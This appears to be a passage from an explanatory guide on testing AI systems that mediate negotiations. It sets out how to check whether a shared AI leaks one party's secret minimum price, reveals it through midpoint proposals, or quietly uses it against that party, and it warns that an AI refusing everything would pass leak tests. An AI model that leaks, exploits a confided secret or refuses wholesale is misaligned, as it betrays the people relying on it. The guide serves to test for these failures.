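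In tests with real people, designers can offer both sides a second proposal after they reach a first agreement, as Yang and Nyarko did. If both sides often accept it, the first agreements probably missed improvements that would have benefited both. Designers should also ask how satisfied each side is. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) measures satisfaction separately from whether the parties settle, because people can accept a settlement and still be unhappy with it.

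This tests for Pareto-optimality, so it detects waste but not unfairness, and it can't find anything when the parties' interests are wholly opposed. It also covers only the terms the designers thought to include.

### Check for leaks

The easiest leak test is to give the AI a secret, such as the seller's $12,000 minimum, and search its messages to the buyer for that number. This search misses hints like "she seems motivated". To catch those, designers can run the same negotiation with two different minimums and show someone only what the buyer saw before the first offer. If that person can guess which minimum the AI was given more than half the time, the AI is leaking. The conversations should last at least ten rounds, because leaks often appear late.

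A proposal can also reveal a secret that the AI never states directly. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $14,000 and knows that a shared AI always proposes the midpoint between his maximum and the seller's minimum. When it proposes $13,000, he can work out that the seller's minimum is $12,000. If he is free to reject the proposal and keep haggling, he can use that knowledge to push for a lower price.

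A shared AI can use a secret against the party that revealed it without disclosing it, for example by setting the price just above the seller's minimum. Leak tests don't detect this, but designers can check for it by changing the secret and seeing whether the price changes. Every leak test also needs some requests that the AI ought to answer, because an AI that refuses to answer anything never leaks.

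### Who should play the parties

Most of these tests can start with AIs playing the parties, but the results depend on which AIs are used. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the employees, success at scheduling fell by 3 to 28 points. When Li and Shi changed the model playing the opponent, failures by one of their small trained models rose from 33 to as many as 49 out of 108. They add that people can build rapport and apply kinds of pressure that a scripted opponent would not. A system that passes with several simulated opponents should therefore also be tested against people who earn more for tricking it or wearing it down.

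Designers also need to repeat the tests whenever they change the underlying model. Qwen3-32B failed 16.5% of PrincipalBench and the later Qwen3.5-27B failed 75.3%, although both come from the same developer.
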